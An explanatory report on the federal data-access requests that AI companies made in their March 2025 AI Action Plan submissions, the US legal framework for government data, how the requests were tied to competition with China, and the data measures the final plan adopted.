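# What AI companies asked for on government data access in 2025 policy submissions

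## The 2025 request for comments and the data the government holds

Developers train AI models with software that works through very large collections of text, images or measurements and adjusts the model until it can predict their patterns. US federal agencies hold a great deal of such data, from weather measurements and satellite images to health statistics. In March 2025, several AI companies asked the White House for easier access to it in response to a general request for ideas on a national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan.

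### The request and the replies

On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). It gave his advisers on science and technology, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The order does not mention access to data.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that led the work, then turned to the public. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), it invited universities, companies, industry groups and state, local and tribal governments to send proposals. The formal request for information (RFI), a federal notice inviting public comment, came out on February 6 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial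 Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). Comments were due by 11:59 p.m. on March 15. (The White House later described this as a seven-week window. By the notice's own dates it was a little over five.)

OSTP asked for "the highest priority policy actions" and suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, export controls, procurement, intellectual property, and data privacy and security. Access to government data was not on the list, but the list was open-ended, so anyone could raise the subject. Companies that asked for federal data therefore did so unprompted, and the others were not avoiding a question by leaving it out.

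The law firm Mintz (2025) reported an early count of 8,755 comments. On April 24, NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research and ran the process, posted 10,068 responses. Before posting them, it tried to remove duplicates and any proprietary, copyrighted or sensitive personal material. NITRD listed the responses beside its April 2025 request for ideas on a national AI research plan, and it intended to consider them for that plan too.

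Very few of the responses came from AI companies. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counted 9,313 responses from individuals. Most of those were extremely short, and about 95% concerned AI and copyright. Only 721 responses looked like submissions from organizations with substantive policy ideas. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the number of organizations at about 755. IFP used AI to extract the recommendations, and when it sorted 4,784 of them by topic, "data & IP" was among the three most popular headings, which could cover both requests for federal datasets and complaints about copied novels. The developers of the most advanced models leaned toward global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, which suggests that federal data was one of their lower priorities.

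The companies' replies are lobbying documents, and OSTP's rules shaped them. Each respondent could send one submission of at most 15 pages, with a statement that it was fit for public release and held no business-proprietary or confidential information. OpenAI's submission, which its chief global affairs officer sent on March 13 (Lehane, 2025), has that statement above a quotation from Trump's order. Companies also wrote to suit the Trump administration. According to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the top AI companies had moved from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to projecting confidence about growth and beating China.

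A submission is good evidence of what a company chose to request publicly from this administration that month. It is much weaker evidence of everything the company wanted, and hardly evidence of what the company was doing. A firm could have been negotiating with an agency over a particular dataset, or copying federal websites every night, without mentioning either in its submission.

### Federal data, web data and closed records

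Press coverage in March 2025 tended to treat "data" as a single subject. Within a few lines, a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025) covered OpenAI's warning about losing fair use, its proposal for access to government-held data, and Lehane's remark that this could include health-care information. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reported Google's view that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data." OpenAI contributed to this by arguing that government data would matter more if copyright rules tightened. But different laws apply to each kind of data, and the government could grant everything a company wanted on one without changing the others.

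Government-held data is whatever federal agencies collect or keep. The photograph of the Earth rising over the Moon that astronaut William Anders took from Apollo 8 in 1968 began as government-held data. Authors Alliance's *The World's Most Prolific Public Domain Publisher (Sec. 105)* (2026) describes a composer who used the astronauts' words in a piece and promoted it with the photograph, without needing anyone's copyright permission. Government-supported data is data that others produce with federal money, as when a university laboratory collects measurements under a National Science Foundation grant.

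A novel on its author's website is another matter. Anyone can read it there, but the author still owns the copyright, and a developer who copies it for training without a license has to rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* sets out:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
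- the nature of the work (copying a factual work is easier to defend than copying a song)
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original

No set number of words or pages is safe, and courts decide case by case. Opening federal files would not change the outcome of any of those cases, but it might give developers other material to train on.

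The government also holds records that it keeps closed, such as a veteran's medical file, one household's answers to a confidential federal survey, or a classified intelligence report. Because these are also government-held data, they get mixed up with public records like the Apollo photograph. Lehane's phrase "health-care information" covers both kinds, from federal tables of hospital statistics that anyone can see to patients' closed files.

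### What the law already allowed

Section 105 of the Copyright Act denies US copyright protection to work that federal employees create as part of their jobs, so a developer does not need a copyright license or a fair use argument to use it. The exemption applies only to US copyright, however, and a contractor may still own the copyright in a database it sells to an agency.

eCFR's *§ 200.315 Intangible property*, the general rule for federal awards, allows a university to copyright what it develops with federal grant money. The funding agency keeps a free and irrevocable license to use the work "for Federal purposes" and to authorize others to do so, and it has a similar right over data from the project. The section doesn't define "Federal purposes", so whether training a commercial model qualifies is open to argument. A developer could therefore still need the university's permission to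 copy a taxpayer-funded study.

The main statute on federal data is the Open, Public, Electronic, and Necessary (OPEN) Government Data Act of January 2019. It requires agencies to keep their data in open formats and list it in an inventory. With some exceptions, data that agencies may release to the public must also be machine-readable, meaning that a computer can process it without human help, and carry a license that lets anyone copy and adapt it for free.

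Detailed instructions for carrying out the OPEN Government Data Act took six years to arrive. Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director, issued them on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) confirmed on February 4 that they remained in effect under Trump, so they were the standing policy when OSTP published its RFI two days later.

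Young (2025), in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, named AI innovation among the aims of open data, and AI developers would probably welcome some of her instructions. Agencies should not publish a table as a scanned image when they could use a plain data file. For security, they may limit how fast outside programs query their servers, but they should not use such limits to stop non-malicious scraping, the automated copying of web pages. When an agency is unsure whether to release something, "openness should prevail."

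The open default does not guarantee public access. An agency can meet the rule on open formats with a file that only its own staff can see. The Act also created no new power to disclose data, so agencies still decide what to release under the standards of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law under which people request federal records, and its nine exemptions. A dataset can therefore be named and described in the public catalog but never released.

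Other laws restrict access to whole classes of records. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars an agency from disclosing a person's record from its filing systems without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies, and violations can bring civil and criminal liability. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act protects information that people and businesses give statistical agencies under a promise of confidentiality. The inventory excludes data on national security systems.

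People may still be identifiable after their names are removed from a dataset. Young told agencies to consider the "mosaic effect," in which a dataset that looks harmless alone identifies people when combined with other sources. This is a particular problem for AI training because developers combine as many sources as they can get.

### The 2019 order

The first Trump administration had already addressed much of this. *Executive Order 13859*, which Trump signed in February 2019, directed the heads of all agencies to review their data and models for ways to widen access for AI researchers outside government. It required agencies to improve documentation and prioritize the datasets that researchers requested, while protecting safety, security, privacy and confidentiality.

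The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 90 days to ask what the public needed, but OMB took about five months. *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models*, published on July 10, 2019, asked separately about public data with technical faults (too big to download or badly formatted), data with restrictions on its use, and data closed to the public. It also asked what terms federal grants and contracts should set for owning and sharing the data they fund. OMB conceded that the datasets on Data.gov, the government's data website, "may or may not be useful or suitable" for AI research.

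Companies were already asking for federal data, including health data, more than five years before the 2025 RFI. Intel (2019) urged OMB to put health-care data first. In Nextgov's *OMB* (2019), Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to the president, called opening up federal data "critical" to AI research, while stressing civil liberties and privacy. By April 2025 he was the director of OSTP, and his office was publishing the comments on the AI Action Plan.

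### Why ask for data that is already public

In early 2025, developers could copy most published federal data for free and with little legal risk, but finding and using it was harder.

Data.gov mostly holds descriptions of datasets. Each agency posts a file listing its datasets, and software at the General Services Administration copies the entries into a central catalog. Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) calls the site a directory and notes that by 2021 it was drawing on more than 1,000 sources. A developer who wants the data itself has to follow the catalog's links and collect it from the agencies' own sites. OMB prescribes one standard for the descriptions but no single format for the data, so files can differ from agency to agency.

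Much may also be missing from the catalog. OMB's instructions apply to data with some structure, such as tables, databases and tagged files, and agencies have discretion over what is structured enough to count, so documents, audio and video can be left out. This is a serious gap for anyone training a language model, because such models learn from running text like reports, manuals and transcripts.

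Paper records are a bigger problem because they aren't machine-readable until someone digitizes them. The Act covers recorded information in any medium, but Young allowed agencies to put off conversions that would cost more than they were worth. The Congressional Research Service points out that agencies don't have to document how they reached that judgment. Agencies may also take material off the web as long as they preserve the official record.

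A company with enough engineers can get around some of these problems by writing its own scraper and cleaning up inconsistent files. But it cannot scan records in an agency's storeroom, and when a column of figures has no label, it will often have to guess what the numbers measure unless someone at the agency writes that down.

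## What each company asked for in March 2025

OpenAI asked the government to digitize paper records, which no outside company can do for itself. It also made two other requests, and the three together take up only a few sentences of its 15-page submission. That was still more than Google or Anthropic wrote about government data. Google gave half a sentence to the release of federal datasets, and Anthropic did not request any training data.

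### OpenAI

Lehane, who signed OpenAI's submission, put the broadest request in its third chapter, on copyright. He asked the government to encourage "more access to government-held or government-supported data." He wrote that this would help AI development in any case but would be "particularly important" if changes in copyright rules cut American companies off from training data. OpenAI was therefore presenting federal data partly as a fallback in case it lost the argument over fair use.

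Government data would be an imperfect fallback if copyright rules tightened. Federal agencies produce many reports and measurements but very few novels or pop songs. Universities can own the copyright in grant-funded work, so tighter rules could also keep developers from using much government-supported material.

The second request, "Digitizing government data currently in analog form," is in the infrastructure chapter. Lehane argued that more accessible or machine-readable records could help developers of all sizes, especially in fields where the government holds the vital data. He cited the National Archives as a model. It uses optical character recognition (software that turns a picture of a page into searchable text) and AI that labels documents with descriptions of their contents.

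This is the only one of the three requests that explicitly offers something in return. Developers who used the data "could work with governments to unlock new insights" for better public policy. The promise is loose, because Lehane didn't say who would pay for the scanning, which developers would owe the government anything, or what would happen if they took the files and offered no insights.

The third request, in the chapter on government adoption of AI, concerns classified data. Lehane wrote that the government needs "models trained on classified datasets" for national security work that has no commercial market, such as geospatial intelligence and classified nuclear tasks. The models would probably have to run on the agencies' own premises. OpenAI also wanted the government to fund the projects and to speed up facility clearances, which companies need to handle classified work and which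 can take a year or longer to get. OpenAI would gain government contracts rather than new material for ChatGPT. Lehane did not discuss whether a company could reuse what it learned from the work in its commercial products.

In the same chapter he asked that agencies be allowed to test AI tools on "real data" before the tools finish the federal security review for cloud software, which he said takes 12 to 18 months. This would put agency records into vendors' systems sooner, though testing a tool on records is different from training it on them.

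Lehane wrote that most of the proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, a policy paper it had recently published, and that the copyright proposal updated it. By his account, the digitizing plan and the classified models both date back to the Blueprint, and he presented the digitizing plan among ideas that "we also have proposed." The general request for government data is in the revised copyright chapter, but he did not say whether the request itself was part of the revision.

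### Google

In a passage on research and the national laboratories, Google (2025) urged the government to "take steps to release government datasets, which can be helpful for commercial training." The first half of that sentence is about making it easier for national security agencies and their partners to use commercial storage and computing. Google was more open than OpenAI about the purpose, but it didn't say which datasets it meant, which agencies held them, or what steps it had in mind.

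Google asked policymakers to make "high-quality datasets" widely available to scientists and institutions, along with computing power and advanced models. It argued that researchers should be innovating rather than struggling to find resources. Google didn't say that the data had to come from the government.

Google wrote much more about data in its next section, under a heading about industry's access to "openly available data that enable fair learning." The section covers copyright, privacy and patents, though the part on patents is about a procedure for challenging patents that the Patent Office granted by mistake. The part on privacy could affect federal data. Google wanted a federal privacy framework to define publicly available data and anonymous data, and to treat both differently from data that identifies people. Such rules might make it easier for a developer to train on a federal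 health table without names. But such a table may not be anonymous, because combining it with other data can reveal who the people in it are. This is the mosaic effect that Young had warned agencies about.

In its chapter on government use of AI, Google also called for more machine-readable documents and for open data standards across the government's cloud systems, so that agencies could use AI themselves and switch suppliers more easily. These changes would also make federal data easier to publish later, although Google did not make that argument.

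Google's submission asked for the release of government datasets, but its public summary of the submission omits this request and mentions data only in a phrase about preserving access "for fair learning." Other companies whose submissions are known mainly through summaries may also have made requests that the summaries leave out.

### Anthropic

In its March 6 submission, Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to collect more data and AI companies to disclose more. It proposed that the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days, ask about AI use at work and at home, including which tasks people use it for. It also proposed that the Annual Business Survey ask firms what types of AI they use and for what, separating language models from other products. Anthropic also wanted the White House to track how investment in computing power relates to economic performance.

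Anthropic ended its submission by urging the administration to encourage AI companies to share more about how they develop and test their models and protect them from theft. It hoped companies would arrive at a common standard of disclosure.

Anthropic was already using federal data for a purpose other than training models. Its Economic Index, launched in February 2025, matches records of the use of its Claude models to O\*NET, a federal database of the tasks in each occupation. Better federal surveys would make that research more informative, so the request was partly in Anthropic's own interest.

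Anthropic also proposed that the White House find every instance of federal employees processing text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. AI systems would then handle a very large amount of government data, but Anthropic did not ask to keep or train on any of it.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Scale AI

For Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the evidence is press coverage rather than the submissions. Axios (2025) saw a summary of Microsoft's submission and listed "access to data" among its requests, along with infrastructure and worker training. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*, written after the government released the comments in April, reported that Microsoft "wants to unlock government and other publicly funded data for AI training."

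Those are PYMNTS's words, but like OpenAI's request, they cover both data the government holds and data it pays for. They also fit what Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told the Senate. MediaPost's *Microsoft: Open Public Government Data For AI Training* quotes him calling the federal government "one of the largest untapped sources" of good data. Microsoft therefore very probably asked for federal data in March, but its exact wording and any conditions are harder to establish.

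Meta gave its submission to the newsletter Platformer. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, most of it argued for open-source AI, meaning models that almost anyone can download and build on. Meta also wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use. PYMNTS described this as a request about "public data," meaning data visible on the web rather than government records. Neither outlet reported a request for government data.

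PYMNTS listed Amazon's main points as energy rules, international standards, workforce education, and moving federal agencies from their own data centers to the cloud. That move would put more government data on commercial servers, but storing an agency's files doesn't give a cloud company the right to train on them.

Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, published a summary of its recommendations, grouped under "Protect, Promote, Unleash, and Innovate." They covered export controls, sales of American technology to allies, government use of AI, and regulation and workforce skills. The summary does not mention access to federal data, and neither does *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), Scale AI's July account of how its recommendations had fared. But a summary this short would also have left out Google's half sentence, so Meta, Amazon and Scale AI may each have made a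 request too minor for a summary to include.

### Shared data for smaller developers

IBM (2025) filed on February 28, before the other large companies. In its chapter on open-source AI, it asked the administration to build "shared computing and data resources" that many developers could use. It suggested a national computing strategy, funding for the National AI Research Resource (a program that gives researchers computing power, datasets and other tools), and better-coordinated public-private initiatives. IBM said the aim was easier access to computing power and did not say whose data the shared resources would contain, so the proposal is hard to read as a request to open federal files. IBM was more definite about disclosure, and wanted developers to document where their training data came from.

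Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets, went into much more detail. Hugging Face (2025) argued that publishers were signing licensing deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars with the makers of closed models. It said the cost of good data was approaching or even passing the cost of the computing needed to train the most advanced models. It worried that only companies as rich as OpenAI could afford this data, which would shut out small developers of open models. OpenAI was concerned instead about losing material that it could otherwise use for free under fair use.

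Hugging Face asked the government to invest in creating and maintaining open datasets, and to offer tax incentives to organizations that contribute to public collections. It named two projects worth supporting, the AI Alliance's Trusted Data Catalog and an effort to use AI to digitize public collections at the Boston Public Library. Neither consists of federal records. It also asked for "greater access to public data in a safe and secure way" for testing models.

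Hugging Face also proposed safeguards, including standard procedures for removing identities, managing consent and tracking how people use the data. For health care and climate science, it suggested data trusts, which are organizations that look after data for the people or institutions it comes from and decide who may use it.

Some trade and community groups also addressed data access, so a company could leave it out of its own submission and still have a trade group raise it. TechNet (2025), whose members include many leading AI developers, wanted the government to open up federal computing and data resources. The GenAI Collective (2025), a network of more than 25,000 founders, researchers and investors, called access to data the greatest bottleneck in AI innovation.

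Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, gave a fuller reason for opening government data than any of the large developers did. In a letter to the official who received the comments, it argued that government datasets can help reduce bias because they are typically larger than private ones and more representative of the population. It complained that agencies "do not prioritize publishing high-impact unclassified datasets" even though the law often requires open data.

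### The requests side by side

| Company | Data requested | Stated reason | Dataset named | Safeguards offered | Offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, copyright chapter | Government-held or government-supported data | Helps AI development, especially if copyright rules tighten | None | None | Nothing |
| OpenAI, infrastructure chapter | Paper records in digital form | Helps developers of all sizes | None | None | Insights for public policy |
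| OpenAI, adoption chapter | Classified data for custom models | No commercial market for such models | None | Security clearances, models on agency premises | Models for the government |
| Google | Government datasets | Helpful for commercial training | None | None | Nothing |
| Google | Datasets for scientists | Lets researchers focus on innovation | None | None | Nothing |
| Microsoft, according to PYMNTS | Government and publicly funded data | AI training | None reported | None reported | Nothing reported |
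| IBM | Shared data resources | Supports open-source developers | None | None | Nothing |
| Hugging Face | Open datasets and public data | Licensing costs shut out small developers | Trusted Data Catalog, Boston Public Library collections | Anonymization, consent, usage tracking, data trusts | Nothing |
| Anthropic | New survey questions, not training data | Shows how AI affects the economy | American Time Use Survey, Annual Business Survey | None | Nothing |

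The large developers proposed no safeguards in their requests for unclassified data. Neither OpenAI nor Google limited its request to harmless material such as weather measurements, which hardly need safeguards, and Lehane had mentioned health-care information.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, did not include training on federal records among the four main elements of its comments. This is weak evidence that CDT was unconcerned, because it filed on March 14, one day after OpenAI and Google, and had almost no time to find and answer a few words in their submissions.

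### Which datasets?

The requests are arguably too vague to act on. Agencies decide on releases one dataset at a time, and an official couldn't tell from Google's request for "government datasets" where to begin. The first Trump administration asked developers in 2019 to identify the datasets they needed, so the companies had years to draw up a list.

The companies had some reasons not to list the specific data they wanted. OSTP asked for priorities for a national strategy in at most 15 pages, which left little room for a list. The government's data catalog is incomplete and outsiders can't easily find out about most paper records, so a developer may not know what to ask for. The submissions were also public, and companies may not have wanted to tell competitors which data they lacked.

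Elsewhere, Microsoft's *Government Data Commons Technical Guide* recommends that governments catalog the public data that matters most for AI, including text, images, audio and video. It describes the most valuable data for training generative models as "authoritative, unique, knowledge dense, recent, and voluminous." An agency could rank its holdings by those criteria without waiting for a company to name specific files. Following the guide would also bring in documents, audio and video that federal inventories can omit.

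But the criteria conflict with some of the requests. OpenAI's plan to digitize paper records would score badly on recency, because those records are rarely recent. Some of the government's most distinctive and detailed files are medical and tax records, which it keeps closed for good reason. A useful list would have to weigh each dataset's value against the harm of releasing it, and the large developers left that work to the agencies.

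### Data that nobody has collected

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in May 2025 that the greater shortage may be of data that does not yet exist. If no one has measured how a family of new alloys behaves under heat, a model will have no measurements to learn from, even if an agency opens every file it has. The think tank's March response to OSTP, *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025), had set out seven priorities, the first of which was faster adoption of AI.

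How much this objection matters depends on what a developer is building. A general language model learns from large amounts of varied text, and agencies already have a great deal of text that they could publish or scan. Releasing it is worthwhile for that purpose and probably much cheaper than commissioning something new. A model for designing materials or drugs needs careful measurements of particular things, so the objection is strong there, and the general requests from OpenAI and Google would do little to address it.

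Hugging Face asked for public money to create datasets as well as maintain them. Anthropic proposed survey questions that would gather information no agency was collecting, though for economists and officials rather than for AI training. Scale AI's summaries of its March submission didn't mention data, but when OSTP later sought ideas for speeding up American science, the company asked for funding to develop and maintain AI-ready datasets.

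## How companies tied data to competition with China

In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all urged the White House to protect America's lead in AI. Of the three, only OpenAI argued in its submission that Chinese developers had an advantage in data, and it used that argument mainly to defend fair use. That spring, Scale AI and Microsoft told Congress that the government's own data could help the United States compete with China.

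### The March submissions

Near the start of OpenAI's submission, Lehane listed China's strategic advantages. The first was that an authoritarian state can "quickly marshal resources," and he listed data before energy, technical talent and money for making chips. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* also highlighted China's ability to gather data. In his clearest example, Lehane wrote that Chinese law requires DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to comply with demands for its users' data, and that the company uses the data to train more capable systems for the Communist Party. He did not mention records held by Chinese agencies.

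Lehane's stronger warning is in the copyright chapter. He had "little doubt" that the PRC's developers would enjoy "unfettered access to data," including copyrighted data. If they did, and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." He expected Chinese developers to ignore other countries' copyright laws, so stricter American rules would hold back only the companies that obeyed them. This is an argument for fair use, and it doesn't depend on how much data Chinese agencies publish.

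Government data appears later, as a fallback in a list of four proposals. Neither that request nor the one about digitizing paper records mentions China. Lehane came closer to linking data to China when he discussed models trained on classified data, because he justified that chapter partly by the PRC's "ambitious targets" for using AI in its administration, security services and military.

Google wrote of "a global AI competition" and named China only when discussing patents. US patent grants to China had grown by over 30% in a year, and Google warned that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American AI work. Google included this warning in its section on data access because it counted patent law among the laws that can impede access. But it did not cite China as a reason to release government datasets.

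Anthropic wrote about China at more length. It wanted tighter controls on chip exports, measures against smuggling, better protection for American models against theft, and government testing of foreign models. It reported that DeepSeek's free R1 model had answered most of the questions it was asked about making biological weapons, even when they were plainly malicious. Anthropic did not suggest that China had an advantage in training data.

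However, Google and Anthropic made that argument through a coalition. AI Progress (2025), whose members also include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told OSTP that restricting training data would help other nations take the lead. It said China was considering copyright laws that wouldn't restrict training. The coalition was writing about copyright and didn't ask for federal records.

The GenAI Collective tied data to competition with China most directly. In March, it recommended treating data as "a strategic asset of vital national security importance" to ensure dominance over China. TechNet made the connection more loosely, describing China's spending on AI and the success of Alibaba's Qwen models before calling for government and industry to work together in several areas, including federal data.

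### Wang and the national AI data reserve

On April 9, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that "China leads on data, the United States leads on compute," and that the two were tied on algorithms (Wang, 2025). He thought the country that won on data would "almost certainly win the AI race." This emphasis was new for Scale AI, whose March summary had mentioned China only in connection with technology exports and government use of AI.

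Wang said China was spending billions of dollars a year on AI-ready data, opening all of its "public" data for training, and subsidizing the work with vouchers and tax breaks. He listed seven cities where the government was building bases for data annotation, which means labeling examples so that a model can learn from them.

The evidence for the first two claims is thin. The spending figure came from Scale AI's own analysis of public materials, and Wang gave no breakdown, so government spending can't be separated from companies' spending. For the claim about public data, he cited an article on China's plan to expand its data-labeling industry, but a government can pay for labeling without releasing any of its own data.

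Wang's main proposal was a National AI Data Reserve, "a centralized data hub for all of the government's AI programs." Agencies would put all their relevant data into it in a form AI systems could use, and share it with one another. The Defense Department was already working on its own version. Wang also wanted Congress to consider tax credits or partnerships to encourage private companies to produce more data.

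The reserve was quite different from what OpenAI and Google had requested. Wang presented it as a resource for agencies and did not propose publishing its contents or letting AI companies train commercial models on them. It might still have been good business for Scale AI, because someone would have to prepare the government's files for use in AI. The company sold training data to Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI and worked for the Defense Department.

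### Smith's case for open data

Microsoft's Brad Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8. According to the committee's official record of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race." Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, named "robust data sources" as one of three things the country needed to win, along with computing power and algorithms.

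In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Smith called the federal government one of the "largest untapped sources" of data and said many of its datasets were inaccessible or unusable for AI development. He cited China's "comprehensive system to manage datasets as a strategic resource" and Britain's National Data Library as evidence that other countries were investing in their data.

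Smith's argument is more modest than Wang's. He did not say in this passage that China was ahead on data, and one of his two examples was an American ally. If a rival and an ally are both organizing their public data, the United States has a reason to do the same, but that hardly shows it is about to lose.

Smith also argued that open data "levels the playing field" by letting startups, universities and nonprofits train models too. Free data does help small developers that can't afford licensing deals. But training also takes computing power, and no startup could get as much out of the same data as Microsoft, which Smith said was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on infrastructure such as data centers.

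### What China does with public data

China has an ambitious data policy. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, traces it to 2020, when Chinese leaders made data a "factor of production" alongside land, labor, capital and technology. Since then the government has promoted exchanges where companies and agencies sell data, and in 2023 it set up a National Data Administration. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), an academic paper on data law, describes this as "an unusually explicit market-building agenda."

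Opening government files to everyone is only part of that agenda. In October 2024, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on public data. The guidelines called for opening the data "in an orderly manner" and exploring "authorized operation," according to *China to boost utilization of public data resources* (Fan, 2024). This means the government brings in specialized institutions to process the data and turn it into products. Some local governments grant companies exclusive rights to use their data. Such rights don't fit Smith's description of the Chinese and British programs as part of a trend toward treating data as "a common good."

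China had not opened all its government data either when Wang testified. Its founding data policy, *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022), calls for restrictions on sharing classified and personally identifiable information. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines on accelerating development, utilization of data resources* (2024) reported that the new guidelines aimed to have the rules "preliminarily established" by 2025. Fan's *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'* (2025) quoted a deputy head of the National Data Administration as saying in December 2025 that authorized operation of public data was "still at an early stage." Eight months later, officials were still planning to standardize these programs and hold departments more accountable for developing their data, according to MLex's *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging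 industries* (2026).

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites a count by Fudan University researchers of 478,205 open datasets from Chinese local and provincial governments as of 2025. Data.gov listed 363,521 in August 2026. The Data.gov count casts doubt on Wang's claim that nearly all US government data was unavailable for improving AI, although it doesn't measure how much more data the agencies keep closed. The Chinese total is less impressive than it looks, because 85% of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023.

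China is also building datasets specifically for AI. *Data as Intellectual Property* (Huang, Fan and Song, 2026) cites a national survey that counted more than 110,000 high-quality datasets in 2025, up 61% in a year. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that 26 government departments had together selected 104 pilot cases. These official figures count activity and don't measure how much the datasets improve AI models. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, found that sources on China cover official mandates and priorities more fully than how problems are noticed and corrected.

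Chinese officials seem worried about a shortage of data. In April 2026, the National Data Administration published a draft of its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The introduction to the English translation describes data as "a growing bottleneck" for Chinese AI, particularly for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. According to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026), the final version also aimed to reduce bottlenecks in annotation, on which Wang said China had "spared no expense."

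Wang was right that China had a more active national data policy than the United States, but his claim that China "leads on data" is much harder to support. China could be short of data and still be ahead of the United States, but neither his testimony nor the official counts compare the data that developers in the two countries can use.

### Chinese developers can download it too

If an agency published a large, clean dataset in a convenient format, as Smith wanted, a laboratory in Beijing could download it on the same day as a startup in Boston. The OPEN Government Data Act calls for licenses that let anyone reuse public data, so the agency could not easily reserve the dataset for Americans.

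Lehane made a similar concession about copyrighted material when he wrote that the PRC "already likely has access to all the same data." He proposed letting American companies use it too. That would at least remove a disadvantage for them, whereas publishing federal data would not if neither country's developers had access to it before.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that developers of the most advanced models have largely exhausted the web, so public text now gives little competitive advantage. It says the scarce material is in companies' operating records, paywalled databases and measurements from machines and sensors. By the same reasoning, a newly published federal archive would give little advantage, because every developer would soon have it.

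Open data could help the United States more than China even if both have equal access to it. If Wang was right that the United States led on computing power, American developers could do more with the same files. Records of American soils, hospitals and regulations are also likely to be most useful to companies with American customers. The size of the advantage would depend on the dataset. A good weather dataset is worth publishing even if it helps both countries equally, but beating China would then be a poor reason to publish it.

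Access to data isn't reciprocal. Some Chinese open-data platforms require a China-based account and personal details before anyone can download a file. The commission's researcher also couldn't open many of the data exchanges' websites and suspected that China was blocking access from abroad.

### Controlled access

An agency could instead keep a dataset off the web and let approved American developers train models on it inside a secure government system. The developers could take the trained models but not the records. This approach fits the argument about China much better, because a Chinese laboratory couldn't simply download the files. Wang's reserve and OpenAI's classified models are closer to this approach than to open data, though both were meant mainly for the government's own use.

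Controlled access would weaken Smith's argument about small developers. Vetting takes time and staff, and if even OpenAI found security clearances too slow, a startup might go out of business while waiting. China faces a similar problem with authorized operation, as officials are trying to encourage new products without letting favored companies profit unfairly from a public asset.

Chinese developers could also benefit from restricted records without seeing them, if a model trained on those records was stolen or released for anyone to download. Anthropic made a similar argument about chips, warning that a single stolen model would give adversaries the product of computing power that export controls had denied them. Preserving the advantage of restricted data would likewise require protecting the models trained on it.

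China might also retaliate, since it warned in a 2022 policy that it would reciprocate if other countries imposed export controls on data. This probably matters less to AI developers, who already have limited access to Chinese data, than to American companies that operate in China and need to move their own records across the border.

Smith's and Wang's proposals could coexist, but not for the same dataset, because Chinese laboratories could also download any file open to every startup. Agencies would have to decide case by case which of their agricultural, geological and health research data to publish and which to restrict. They are poorly prepared to do this because, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission points out, nothing requires them to assess the value of their data.

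## What the government adopted and what companies asked for next

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan treats data mainly as a resource for science, and it doesn't order any agency to give AI companies government data for commercial training. Companies came closer to getting access to federal data through the Genesis Mission, a research program that President Trump launched four months later, but they have to join a project and accept the government's terms.

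### The plan's measures on data

The plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, calls high-quality data "a national strategic asset" and warns that other countries have "raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data. Its goal is for the United States to create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI while protecting privacy and confidentiality. It recommends five measures toward that goal, without deadlines or budgets:

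- The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across agencies, should recommend minimum quality standards for the biological, chemical, materials and other scientific data used to train models.
- OMB should issue regulations that a 2018 law on confidential statistics already required. They would make it easier for statistical agencies to get other agencies' data and would widen secure access to confidential records.
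- The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy (DOE) should set up secure computing environments for using AI on restricted federal data.
- NSF's National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project, should get an online portal where the public and federal agencies can find out about such uses.
- The NSTC should lead several agencies in exploring a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models.

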